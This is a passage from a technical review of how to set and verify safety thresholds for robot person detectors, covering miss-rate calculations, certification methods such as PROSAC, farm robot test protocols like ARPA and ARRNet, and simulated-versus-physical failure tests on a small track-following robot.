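harmful events per year = encounters per year × miss rate × share of harm that other safeguards don't avert

Suppose, using invented figures, that people come near a working robot 20 times a year, that warnings and other safeguards avert 90% of the harm when the detector misses someone, and that the manufacturer accepts at most 0.001 harmful events a year. The detector may then miss at most 0.001 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.0005 of encounters, or one in 2,000. If the good detector in Adam's model missed 1% of encounters, it would cause 0.02 harmful events a year, 20 times the accepted maximum.

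The miss rate in this equation is per encounter, not per frame. If the detector misses a person in one frame but finds them in the next, while they are still 9 m away, the encounter does not count as a miss. It does count as a miss if the detector first finds the person at 5 m, even if it detects them in every later frame.

The 90% figure for the share of harm that the safeguards avert is the least reliable of the three. If they avert only half the harm, the tolerable miss rate falls to 0.0001. The safeguards may also work worst when the detector does, since fog that hides a person from the camera also hides the robot's flashing light from the person. The calculation should therefore use the share of harm they avert when the detector misses a person, which is probably lower than the share they avert overall.

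The limit of 0.001 is a value judgement, and it applies to one robot. A company with 100 such robots would be accepting one harmful event every ten years.

Like a weighted mean score, the equation limits only the average over all conditions. If one encounter in 20 takes place in fog and the detector never misses anyone in other conditions, it could miss 1% of people in fog and still meet the limit of 0.0005. Applying that limit to each condition in the operating domain prevents this, and testers then don't need to know how often each condition occurs.

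The allowed miss rate requires a recall of at least 0.9995 under degradation. The relative robustness score is the fraction of its clean recall that a detector keeps, so a detector with a clean recall of 0.9999 needs a score of at least 0.9996. A detector with a clean recall of 0.98 would fail even with a score of 1.

### How many trials it takes

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no miss can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 0.05. The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore:

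p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a bound of 0.0005, n must be about 5,990. The table shows the same calculation for other miss rates and the harm each would cause in the strawberry example.

| Miss rate to demonstrate | Harmful events per year in the example | Trials needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2,995 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 5,990 |

At 20 encounters a year, one robot would need about 300 years to complete 5,990 trials. A single miss raises the requirement to about 9,500 trials. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the maximum allowed, would have a 45% chance of missing at least one person in 5,990 trials.

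In virtual testing, a computer can produce 6,000 foggy images in minutes, but images made from the same photograph are not independent trials. Suppose that testers take 60 photographs of people in a tunnel and add fog at 100 densities to each, and the detector finds everyone in all 6,000 images. If the detector finds a man in a yellow jacket at one density, it will almost certainly find him at the next. The images also don't include a child, a crouching worker or anyone else whom the testers didn't photograph.

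Survey statisticians roughly correct for such clusters by counting n images as about n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where k is the number of variants per photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. At a correlation of 0.9, the 6,000 images count as 67, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.4%, almost 90 times the limit. Adding fog densities would hardly change this bound, but adding photographs would lower it, provided that they show different people, clothes, postures, places and nights, in roughly the mix that the robot will meet.

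The variants are still useful for finding the density at which the detector no longer finds the man in the yellow jacket, but they can't show how well it would detect people the camera never recorded.

### A pass rule for the worst setting

The calculation so far covers one fixed condition. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a whole range of attack settings. The method applies to image classifiers, which give each image one label, under attacks that change the pixels slightly.

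An attack has settings, such as how many steps it takes and how large each step is, which Feng and colleagues denote by λ. The adversarial risk R(λ) is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after an attack with those settings. The maximum risk R* is the highest R(λ) over all the settings considered. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if the test meets this condition:

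P(test declares R* ≤ α, although in truth R* > α) ≤ ζ

In their experiments, α is 0.10 and ζ is 0.05, so a model whose worst-case risk exceeds 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The procedure is a hypothesis test that presumes the model unsafe. Testers take n images that played no part in training, attack all of them with one choice of settings, and record the share R̂ on which the attack succeeds. They then compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few successes if the true risk were above α:

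p(λ) = min{ exp(−n · h(R̂, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n · R̂⌉) }

Here h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α. Testers repeat this for the other settings and keep the largest p-value. The model passes if that value is at most ζ. No correction for testing many hypotheses is necessary. Such a correction is usually needed because one test may succeed by luck, but here the model has to pass under every setting.

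Trying every setting would take too long, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the settings tried so far to predict where the worst one is likely to be. The search may stop short of the true maximum, so they compare its result with a value somewhat stricter than ζ to keep the guarantee. In a check against an exhaustive search of 100 settings, the optimiser's p-value settled above the true maximum, so it erred on the safe side.

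With 1,000 images, α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, a model passes if the attack's worst setting succeeds on no more than about 80 images. If no attack succeeds, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as for trials without a miss. For α = 0.0005, a tester would again need 5,990 images, and the model would pass only if no setting of the attack succeeded on any of them.

Feng and colleagues applied the test to nine classifiers and five forms of attack, at increasing strengths. Larger models were safer than smaller ones of the same family, and vision transformers were safer than ResNets, an older type of network. Training on attacked images helped, but made the models considerably less accurate on clean ones. White-box attacks did more damage at lower strengths than black-box ones.

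The guarantee holds only if the images are independent draws from the population that the model will face, and the kind of attack and its maximum strength are fixed in advance. The test controls only the risk of passing an unsafe model, and it may reject safe ones. A ζ of 0.05 also does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. A developer who submits 20 unsafe versions, each tested on fresh images, has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An assessor would have to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

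For the strawberry robot, the settings could be fog density, lamp glare and viewing angle instead of an attacker's step size, and an attack would succeed if the detector missed a person. The detector would then have to pass in the worst combination of these conditions. Feng and colleagues say their method extends to other measures of loss with some modifications, but they haven't tried it on a person detector.

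### Which objections to certificates apply

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They are mainly concerned with certificates for single images, which guarantee that the model's answer stays the same if the image changes by less than a stated radius. Such a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the resulting wrong answer can be certified too. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that always produces the same answer with the same confidence, and so would be certified on every image.

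This objection largely doesn't apply to PROSAC, which compares the model's answers with the correct labels over a whole set of images and doesn't certify individual ones. Attackers also can't use its result the way Cullen and colleagues fear, because a pass doesn't include a radius that would show them where to search.

Like the relative scores, PROSAC ignores errors on clean images, so a useless person detector that never finds anyone has an adversarial risk of zero and passes. A robot's threshold therefore has to limit the sum of the clean miss rate and the adversarial risk. In the example, this sum may not exceed 0.0005.

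Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate covers only one way of measuring the size of a change. It may not cover an attacker who rotates the image, or who alters a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. This objection applies more strongly to PROSAC than to the certificates they had in mind. A conventional certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas PROSAC covers only one named attack and its settings. A better attack with the same maximum strength could succeed against a model that has passed.

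Cullen and colleagues' complaint about reference datasets also applies to PROSAC. Its 1,000 images come from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, so a pass provides no guarantee for a polytunnel at night. Their warning about a false sense of security applies too. PROSAC's full title includes the phrase "Provably Safe Certification", which a buyer could easily take to mean more than a bounded error rate for one attack on one population of images. Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that partial protection is better than none, but answer that such protection can make users neglect other measures. That seems a reason to print the attack, its strength and the source of the images next to every pass, rather than to give up the test.

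### Aircraft, trains and redundant detectors

Aircraft engineers already derive thresholds from risk. Their safety analysis assigns each subsystem a permitted probability of failure, commonly 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for the most severe failures. Testing a whole neural network could not demonstrate a failure probability that low. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) therefore judge each output as the network runs.

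Katz and colleagues' program makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the incoming image and counts how many the network puts in the same class as the original. A correct answer tends to be stable, but an attacked image is often close to a boundary between classes, so many of its copies change class. The program accepts the output if the count is above a threshold and otherwise refers the image to a human expert. They set a separate threshold for each class, using clean and attacked images, and gave more weight to detecting attacked images than to accepting clean ones.

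The program was tested on two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. It caught between 86% and 99% of attacked images and accepted between 50% and 99% of clean ones, depending on the class and the network. It did best on frogs, where both rates were 99% on one of the networks. Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards. The frog result comes from 452 attacked images, so even a test with no errors could only have shown that the error rate was below about 0.7%.

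A strawberry robot has no expert on call at night, so it would have to stop whenever the program flagged an image. At the rate found with cats, it would stop for half of the clean images. The program also can't catch every miss. If the detector fails to see a person in dark clothing in the original image and in all 1,000 copies, its answer doesn't change, so the program won't flag the image.

Railway engineers can accept a weaker detector if they install several. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses driverless freight trains and takes 10⁻⁷ undetected obstacles per hour as tolerable, because a collision with a freight train endangers few people. The paper's basic module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does.

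The paper assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. With two obstacles or periods of degraded images a day, one module fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its inputs. With three independent modules, the rate falls to (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below the limit.

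Combining independent detectors could help the strawberry robot too. Two that each miss 2% of encounters would together miss 0.04%, just under the limit of 0.05%, and 149 trials without a miss are enough to show that a detector misses no more than 2%. More detectors also mean more false alarms, because any one channel can stop the machine. If each of the train's six channels raised a false alarm on 1% of occasions, the train would brake on almost 6%.

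The train's failure rate depends on whether its six channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test this for two channels by identifying the pixels on which each based its answer and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. But two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothes. If one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss, the train's failure rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. Such shared failures are plausible, as all three detectors in *AegisBench* found nobody in the darkest images. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect fog or snow and trigger an emergency stop, but this helps only in conditions that a sensor can detect.

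Gleirscher and colleagues look for blind spots by sorting obstacle images into groups whose members the network treats alike. They draw images at random until every known group has appeared, then continue until an unknown group of a given frequency would probably have appeared too. Unlike a bare count of misses, this method indicates which kinds of obstacle the tests have covered. It doesn't reduce the number of trials, because being 95% sure of meeting a group that makes up 0.0005 of all obstacles again takes 5,990 independent draws. Redundancy reduces the number of trials only if testers assume that the channels fail independently. Checking that assumption directly means counting how often all channels miss the same person.

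### Thresholds relative to a baseline or a person

Requiring a new detector to beat an existing one, or to do at least as well as a human observer, doesn't limit the harm, though many developers would find it easier than setting an absolute threshold. If the old detector misses 4% of encounters and the new one misses 2%, the new one passes, but its miss rate is still 40 times the limit in the strawberry example. Such a comparison is useful after a software update, to check that a detector that had already met an absolute threshold hasn't become worse.

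Human performance is a more reasonable standard where the robot replaces a person who watched for others, such as a tractor driver. Even then, the standard depends on the person, how tired they are and the light. An observer who overlooks 1% of people would also exceed the example's limit, by a factor of 20. Unlike people, robots with the same software all have the same blind spots.

### A margin for the gap between virtual and physical tests

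The limit of 0.0005 applies to real encounters. If the evidence comes from virtual tests, part of the allowance has to go to false passes, the encounters in which the detector finds the person virtually and misses them physically. Let v be the virtual miss rate and f the share of encounters that are false passes. The physical miss rate is at most v + f, so the requirement becomes:

v ≤ 0.0005 − f

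If f is 0.0003, the virtual miss rate may be at most 0.0002. This raises the required recall from 0.9995 to 0.9998 and the required number of virtual trials without a miss from 5,990 to almost 15,000. If f is 0.0005 or more, even a perfect virtual result is not good enough.

A safety factor would be an unreliable alternative. It might assume, for instance, that a detector misses at most three times as many people in reality as in simulation, but that assumption fails when virtual and physical failures are unrelated, as Stocco and colleagues found with attacks on their model car. A detector with no virtual misses would then get no margin, since three times zero is zero.

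Estimating f takes many physical trials. After 100 paired trials without a false pass, f could still be as high as 3%, about 60 times the entire allowance. Showing that f is below 0.0003 would take nearly 10,000 paired trials, more than the physical campaign the virtual tests were meant to replace.

A manufacturer in this position would do better to change the other terms of the equation. With a miss rate of 3% and safeguards that avert 90% of the harm, encounters would have to fall from 20 a year to one every three years to meet the limit of 0.001 harmful events a year. Guevara and colleagues already regard restricted access to the tunnels during treatment as mandatory, and a door that is kept locked might make encounters that rare.

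## Physical trials with dummies and people on farms and in public places

To check a virtual score physically, a manufacturer needs a test that others can repeat. ARPA 4 comes close to being such a test for farm robots. In it, a robot has to stop before it touches a child-sized dummy. INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, runs the test for manufacturers at Montoldre. It belongs to the Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA), a series of tests that INRAE developed with French robot makers.

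### A child-sized dummy between artificial crop rows

In ARPA 4, the robot drives in a straight line at a steady speed between rows of artificial vegetation. Testers place the dummy at points in its path that together cover the area where the robot could hurt someone. AgrifoodTEF, a European network of test sites for farm technology, says in its test description, *ARPA 4*, that the dummy stands in one position and lies down in two. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), who compare French and Japanese procedures in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, specify that it lies first along the robot's direction of travel and then across it. The lengthways position is probably the hardest for a camera, because little more than the feet or the head faces the robot.

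The dummy is the size of a child because children are harder to detect than adults. It wears matt clothing, and testers can heat it to body temperature, which affects thermal cameras but not ordinary ones. The dummy largely follows ISO 19206-2:2018, a standard for targets used to test car safety systems.

During each run, a laser tracker measures the robot's path and speed to the millimetre. The robot passes if it stops before any part of it, including its tools, touches the dummy. AgrifoodTEF gives no minimum distance, number of runs or required success rate, so a stop 1 cm from the dummy seems to count as much as a stop 2 m away. This is reasonable for a robot that can only hurt people by running into them, but the strawberry robot could pass even if its ultraviolet light reached the dummy several metres before the robot stopped.

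The tracker's measurements are more useful than the pass result for checking a virtual test. They show where the robot started to brake, and so roughly where it first reacted to the dummy. If a simulated robot starts to brake 6 m from the dummy and the real one at 2 m, the simulation is badly wrong, even though both pass.

The test takes about five days, and AgrifoodTEF warns that soil and weather may prevent testing in winter. The manufacturer agrees with the testers beforehand on the safety features to examine, and sends someone to configure the robot. The test report belongs to the manufacturer alone. These terms are ordinary for a commercial service, but they let the manufacturer keep a failed test secret. Outsiders can compare ARPA 4 results with virtual scores only if manufacturers publish both.

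### The olive-green obstacle of ISO 18497

ARPA 1 replaces the dummy with a standard obstacle, which Piovaccari and colleagues say represents a seated person. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robots in shared spaces, gives the obstacle's dimensions. It is a cylinder 53 cm high and 38 cm wide, with a smaller one, 27 cm high and 14 cm wide, on top. The obstacle is matt, olive-green plastic, and testers fill it with water.

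The robot drives towards the obstacle in undisturbed surroundings. Testers place the obstacle straight ahead of the robot first, and then to the sides. The robot has to give an audible or visible alarm when the obstacle enters the warning zone, and it must stop before a collision. NARO, the Japanese research organisation whose tractor test uses the same obstacle, defines the hazard zone as the area where the machine's movement could do severe damage. The warning zone is the area around the machine from which people may enter the hazard zone.

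This green barrel is a poor target for a person detector, because a network trained to mark people should ignore it. A robot that relied on its person detector alone would therefore drive into the barrel. If the robot does stop, a laser scanner, radar or depth camera has probably found the barrel. ARPA 1 is a sensible test of obstacle detection in general, but its result can't confirm or refute a virtual score for finding people. Piovaccari and colleagues note that the Japanese procedure doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles, whereas the French one has a separate test with the heated dummy.

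ARPA 2 covers bad weather. The robot stands still in a chamber that produces fog and rain, and testers place the standard obstacle at the edge of the hazard zone and then at the edge of the warning zone. Before each kind of weather test, they do a run without the obstacle. Otherwise, a sensor that mistakes the fog itself for an obstacle would get a perfect result. The INRAE poster *Tests to evaluate agricultural technologies with embedded AI via AgrifoodTEF* (Sanchez Vargas and Berducat, 2023) also lists night among the conditions.

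ARPA 2 therefore includes weather but no human shape or movement. ARPA 3 checks whether the robot stays inside its work area. ARPA 4 uses a human shape and a moving robot, without controlled fog or rain. If a virtual test predicted that a robot would miss a child in fog, none of the four tests would show whether the prediction was right.

The tests draw on the international standard in different ways. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) has four parts, and the second covers protection against obstacles and the fourth covers verification. According to AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 1*, the ARPA 1 protocol is in Annex D.2 of the fourth part. ARPA 2 uses the standard's obstacle, and ARPA 4 follows its principles with a different target. However, ISO (2024) labels the annexes on test objects and test procedures "informative", meaning they offer guidance and impose no requirements, so a manufacturer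 can apply the standard without running ARPA 1.

The annex on test objects is also meant for developing simulations, so some virtual testing is expected. The final draft of the second part, also titled *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), describes general design principles, but more specific standards for individual machines take precedence over them.

International work on a common test continues. INRAE's *Study of standards and procedures* reports that the OECD, whose tractor codes date from 1959, is considering tests to certify autonomous farm vehicles. A presentation from CSAM (2026), a United Nations centre for agricultural machinery, describes one proposed test for tractors. The tractor stands still with its autonomous mode enabled, testers put obstacles in the hazard zone, and the tractor must not move off. Unlike a test with an approaching robot, this covers a worker kneeling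 beside a parked machine. The OECD (2025) also lists virtual tests as a topic in an overview of its work on the codes.

### Recorded images first, then people, then a moving robot

The University of Lincoln's test on recorded images is the first of three tests in a sequence by ARRNet, the British Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network. The second is a live detection test and the third is a stopping test. A robot must pass each test before attempting the next.

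ARRNet's *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025) has testers run the detector on every image sequence in a public dataset. They calculate precision and recall, using the common IoU minimum of 0.5 unless they choose another value. They must report the IoU minimum and the confidence threshold.

The procedure sets no pass mark, which is odd for a test that decides whether a robot may go near volunteers. Each project has to define its own, and the procedure gives a precision and recall of 0.9 as an example. The dataset is public, so a developer could train on the test images. Testers also don't add any fog, blur or darkness to the images, so even a pass by a detector that wasn't trained on them is little evidence of robustness.

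In ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), the robot stays still on a path 10 to 20 m long and 2 to 4 m wide, in a polytunnel or a similar place. Testers present dummies 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, a dummy on a trolley, real adults, an empty trolley and cardboard boxes. The adults wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, and may carry a tray or stand partly hidden. An observer notes whether the robot signals a detection. The first version, from August 2025, didn't require an audible or visible signal, but the revision a month later did. The score is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. The procedure sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials.

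ARRNet's *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (2025) is much more specific. The robot drives towards a dummy, a trolley or a box at about 0.5 to 1 m/s, and testers repeat each trial at least five times. The table compares the requirements with those of ARPA 4 and COVR.

| Test | Target | Robot | Runs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA 4 | Child-sized dummy, standing or lying | Drives between artificial rows | No number given | Stop before any contact |
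| ARRNet, off-line | People in recorded images | None | All image sequences | Set by each project |
| ARRNet, live | Dummies, real adults, objects | Stands still | No minimum | None set |
| ARRNet, stopping | Dummies and objects | About 0.5–1 m/s | At least 5 per trial | Detection in 95% of trials; reaction within 0.5 s; 0.3 m clearance; stop within 5 cm of the calculated point; no collision |
| COVR | Standard obstacle | Up to 110% of planned speed | At least 10 per case | Distance from the risk assessment, in every run |

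With five trials, a robot can meet the 95% requirement only by detecting the obstacle every time, since a single miss gives 80%. The ban on collisions also leaves little room for error, because a robot that misses a stationary dummy in its path will normally hit it. Even so, by the calculation used for the strawberry robot, five successes out of five are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%. Ten out of ten, as in COVR, only lowers this limit to 26%.

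For the 0.3 m clearance, ARRNet cites a paper on stopping a robotic vehicle with an infrared distance sensor. Unlike the strawberry robot's threshold, the clearance doesn't come from an analysis of harm.

ARRNet's light range is harder to defend. Its live and stopping tests for vision systems use 100 to 1,000 lux, a range taken from a standard for service robots. COVR's sample form for a farm test lists 10,000 lux at 11 a.m. on a day in May. ARRNet's range therefore excludes ordinary daylight as well as the night, when the Thorvald treats strawberries. A detector could pass the whole sequence of tests without being tested in the light in which it will work.

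### Test pieces in a park and a station underpass

Most people near a farm robot are adults who work there, while a robot in a park may meet a child who has never seen one. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* covers a litter-collecting robot for parks, a sweeping robot for a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station, and a library robot that stayed attached to its charger and needed no collision tests.

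Experts in occupational safety and product certification found few suitable standards. Existing test pieces mostly represent healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace, so the experts designed their own for the park. Two of these represent a five-year-old child. The standing child is 1 m tall and consists of a cylinder 12 cm wide on top of a tapering lower part. The squatting child is a cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm wide. The experts covered both in denim or in molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. They also used a hiking pole, because someone may fall if the robot knocks it away, and the chrome grill leg that the robot's camera missed. The leg is shiny and only 1.1 cm thick, so even a safety laser scanner can miss it.

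The researchers say that the camera detected the objects "in most instances" but give no count for each object, so readers cannot tell whether it ever missed the squatting child. The tests also measured obstacle detection rather than recognition of people, since the camera was supposed to react to poles and pipes too.

Because only the bumper had a safety function, the experts tested what happens on contact by driving the robot at 0.3 m/s into devices that imitate the give of human tissue and measure force. They noted that the robot moved faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable force. The bumper protects people by limiting the force of a collision, so a robot that relied on it alone would fail ARPA 4, where any contact is a failure, although it might be acceptable in a park at low speed.

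The underpass robot is bigger and heavier, and has a certified laser scanner at the front. It detected and stopped in time for several objects, including the black cylinder from a standard for floor-cleaning machines. It also stopped at the edge of a staircase. These passes are good evidence about the scanner, but a buyer can't use them to judge a camera-based person detector.

All these safety trials took place in closed-off areas. The experts skipped them when the robots moved on to public operation, on the grounds that nobody had changed the robots. However, the researchers also write that they developed the robots continuously and did not systematically record software versions, so nobody can confirm that the robots in the public park ran the software that had passed. The public runs give some informal evidence that the robots avoid people. In Munich, the robot missed litter mainly because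 it steered around people, but nobody counted how many people it should have avoided.

### A cylinder is not a person

Test pieces make physical trials repeatable but less realistic. The pieces for safety laser scanners come in a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy, a white one that reflects 80 to 90%, and one that reflects light straight back at the sensor. These cover the difficult cases for a laser scanner well. A camera depends more on contrast, so a black cylinder may be easy to detect against a white wall but very hard against a dark hedge. A neural network also relies on features such as heads and limbs, which a cylinder lacks.

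Human-shaped dummies are better in this respect, but they don't move like people. ARRNet's dummy crosses the path on a trolley at up to 1 m/s with its legs still, while Kurzidem and colleagues assumed a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. ARPA 4 doesn't require the dummy to move. Its dummy is hard to detect because it is small and may be lying down, but a running child gives the robot much less time to react.

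Of the farm tests, only ARRNet's live test includes real people. The robot doesn't move in that test, which is sensible because volunteers shouldn't be used to find out whether a moving robot brakes. In Ulm, people did stand as obstacles in the area that the underpass robot was cleaning, and it avoided them all in the public run, but that robot has a certified laser scanner. ARRNet's live test could show how well dummies replace people if testers presented both in the same positions and light and compared the detection rates. A large difference would cast doubt on the stopping test, which uses only dummies. However, ARRNet's procedure classes dummies as "human obstacles", and testers have to record only whether the target was a human or an obstacle, so a report could easily combine the results for dummies and people.

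### Weather and repetitions

COVR asks outdoor testers to cover different sunlight, day and night, bare and overgrown ground, fog, dust and rain, and to test every relevant combination. Two states each for light, vegetation, fog, dust and rain give 32 combinations. Testing each one with the obstacle at the centre and at both ends of the detection zone, ten times per position, would take 960 runs at a single speed. Testers can't control the weather outdoors, so they would have to wait for some combinations, such as fog at night.

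Recording the conditions is hard as well. COVR's form has fields for light in lux, dust in milligrams per cubic metre and rain in millimetres, but fog can only be "none", "low", "medium" or "high", which is too vague to reproduce in a simulator. The form's field for overall visibility in metres is more helpful if the simulator can also use metres. Artificial fog is easier to measure, but it may not closely resemble natural fog.

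COVR also excludes vision systems from tests in vegetation higher than the 80 cm obstacle, because the plants would hide it. It recommends that robots not work among plants as tall as people. If farmers use them there anyway, the test will not cover some of the places where a camera is most likely to miss someone.

COVR forbids any change to the robot's program after a successful test and requires a new validation if someone makes one. A developer who retrains a neural network every few months would therefore have to repeat the physical tests each time, which is a strong practical reason to want virtual tests that agree with them.

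### Detecting a person and stopping in time

A physical test usually reports whether the robot stopped, while a virtual test reports the share of people the detector found in a set of images. These results can differ widely even if both are correct. For example, a detector that processes ten images a second and finds a standing person in 30% of them would fail an off-line test that requires a recall of 0.9. In a live test where the person stands in view for two seconds and one detection counts as a success, the same detector would succeed in 99.9% of trials if its misses were independent. Another detector might find 95% of all people in the dataset but never anyone who is crouching, so it would pass the off-line test but fail every live trial with a crouching worker.

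Timing causes a similar problem in ARRNet's stopping test. The moving dummy enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives, and the 0.5-second limit starts at detection, so it doesn't restrict how long the robot takes to detect the dummy. At 1 m/s, the robot is 5 m away when the dummy appears. If it travels 0.5 m while reacting and, say, another 0.5 m while braking, the detector can miss the dummy for 3.7 seconds and the robot will still stop 0.3 m short of it. If somebody steps out 1 m ahead of the same robot, it reaches them just as it comes to a halt, even with instant detection.

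COVR measures the distance to the obstacle only after the robot has stopped, so a late detection followed by hard braking can give the same result as an early one followed by gentle braking. ARRNet's stopping test is better in this respect because testers also record the time and distance of each detection. One passage of the COVR protocol also has the comparison backwards, so that a robot would fail for stopping too far from the obstacle.

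Testers also can't tell from a stop alone which sensor caused it. A robot with a camera and a laser scanner may stop for a dummy that its person detector missed. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (2025) describes a related problem with existing facilities, which either test single sensors in fixed set-ups or treat the whole robot as a black box under constrained conditions. The paper proposes mobile equipment that records the true positions of objects in the field.

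Saving the robot's camera images and the detector's output, with exact times, would solve much of this. Testers could then see whether the detector found the dummy, in which images and at what distance. They could also add virtual fog to the saved images, run the same detector on them, and compare the result with a physical run in real fog. Logging on board the robot is optional in ARRNet's live test, but it should be compulsory in a trial meant to check a virtual score.

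## Repeating simulated failures on a real robot

Measuring congruence requires virtual and physical results for the same robot and perturbations. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) collected both for a small wheeled robot called the LeoRover. They searched in a simulator for patches of image noise that make the robot leave its track, then tried 60 of them on the real robot.

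The LeoRover follows a track and doesn't detect people, so its failure rates don't apply to person detectors, but the search method, the design of the physical check and the calculations do.

Coloured tape marks the edges of the track. A neural network trained on 16,048 images receives each frame from the robot's front camera and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. A mistake in one frame changes where the robot goes and therefore what the camera records next.

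### How the search works

Each perturbation consists of up to ten circular patches of random noise, with radii of 3 to 10 pixels. Together, the patches cover less than a tenth of the image. They stay in the same place in every frame, so their nearest natural equivalent is dirt on the lens, although dirt looks different.

A perturbation fitted to a single image may have no effect on the next frame, so Sohail and colleagues try each candidate on 51 images. A program chose these by grouping the training images by appearance and by the robot's speed and turning at that moment, then taking one from each group. Appearance alone would not be enough, because two views that look alike can require different turns.

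The search has two objectives:

f₁ = (1/51) × Σ |turning speed for the altered image − turning speed for the original|

f₂ = number of altered pixels

The program searches for perturbations with a large f₁ and a small f₂, so that a little noise has a big effect on the steering. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which improves its candidates through random changes and selection. It keeps an archive of up to 20 perturbations. In each round it picks one at random and adds, removes, moves or resizes a patch, then applies the result to all 51 images and calculates both objectives.

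The program discards the new perturbation if an archived one is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Otherwise it adds the new one and removes any archived ones that are worse by the same test. For example, a perturbation that changes the turning speed by 0.3 with 500 pixels replaces one that changes it by 0.2 with 800. One that changes it by 0.4 with 900 pixels can stay because its effect is stronger, although it uses more pixels. If the archive grows beyond 20 perturbations, the program removes one that closely resembles others in effect and number of pixels.

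The program uses an explanation map to place the noise. The map is made with Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. The method fades an image in from black in 50 steps and adds up how strongly the output reacts to each pixel. Sohail and colleagues sum the sizes of these contributions over the 51 images. The program adds patches mostly where the sum is high and removes or shrinks them mostly where it is low.

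Using one map for all images makes sense on a track because the tape usually appears in similar parts of the frame. People can appear almost anywhere in a robot's view, so a map for a person detector would be flatter and probably help less. The first objective would also need to change, for instance to the average drop in the detector's confidence for the people in the images.

Sohail's team ran the search 30 times, with 1,000 rounds each, and obtained 600 perturbations. They tested each one twice in the robot simulator Gazebo, because its results vary from run to run. The simulator tests are necessary because a perturbation that causes a large change in steering on still images doesn't always take the robot off the track.

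They also compared the full method with three reduced variants. The table gives the median, across searches, of the share of perturbations that made the simulated robot leave the track.

| Variant | Images per candidate | Archive during search | Explanation map | Perturbations that cause a failure | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided search | 51 | No | No | 53.85% | 63 min |
| Single image | 1 | Yes | No | 50.0% | 49 min |
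| Several images | 51 | Yes | No | 57.5% | 76 min |
| Full method | 51 | Yes | Yes | 70.0% | 99 min |

The last two rows differ only in the use of the map, and the 12.5-point difference between them is statistically significant. The evidence for using several images is weaker, because the rise from 50% to 57.5% is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All variants had the same number of rounds, but the full method took 30% longer than the same search without the map, so a comparison with equal computing time would have been fairer.

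The archive by design includes small, weak perturbations as well as strong ones. The 70% therefore depends partly on the mix and is not a robustness score for the robot.

### Sixty perturbations on the real robot

Each physical run needed manual set-up, a battery check and a reset, so Sohail and colleagues tested only 60 of the 600 perturbations. They chose 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track, ten quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten after a long time. They also chose 30 that had not caused a simulated failure, of which ten altered few pixels, ten a medium number and ten many.

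The real robot drove once with each perturbation. After every recharge or reconnection, it first had to complete two laps without noise. This is a sensible control, because a failing battery or a bad connection might make the robot leave the track regardless of the noise.

The team don't explain how they added the noise to the real camera's images. Presumably software added it before the images reached the network. If so, the runs used a real camera, wheels and floor, but no real disturbance such as dirt.

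The table compares the outcomes. Each perturbation appears twice, because the team compared its single physical run with both of its simulator runs.

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The real robot therefore left the track with 43 of the 60 perturbations. Almost every simulated failure recurred, whereas Stocco and colleagues found that attacks on their model car succeeded much more easily in simulation. A simulated failure is good evidence of a real one here, but weaker evidence than 58 out of 61 suggests, because someone who predicted failure for every selected perturbation would have been right 72% of the time.

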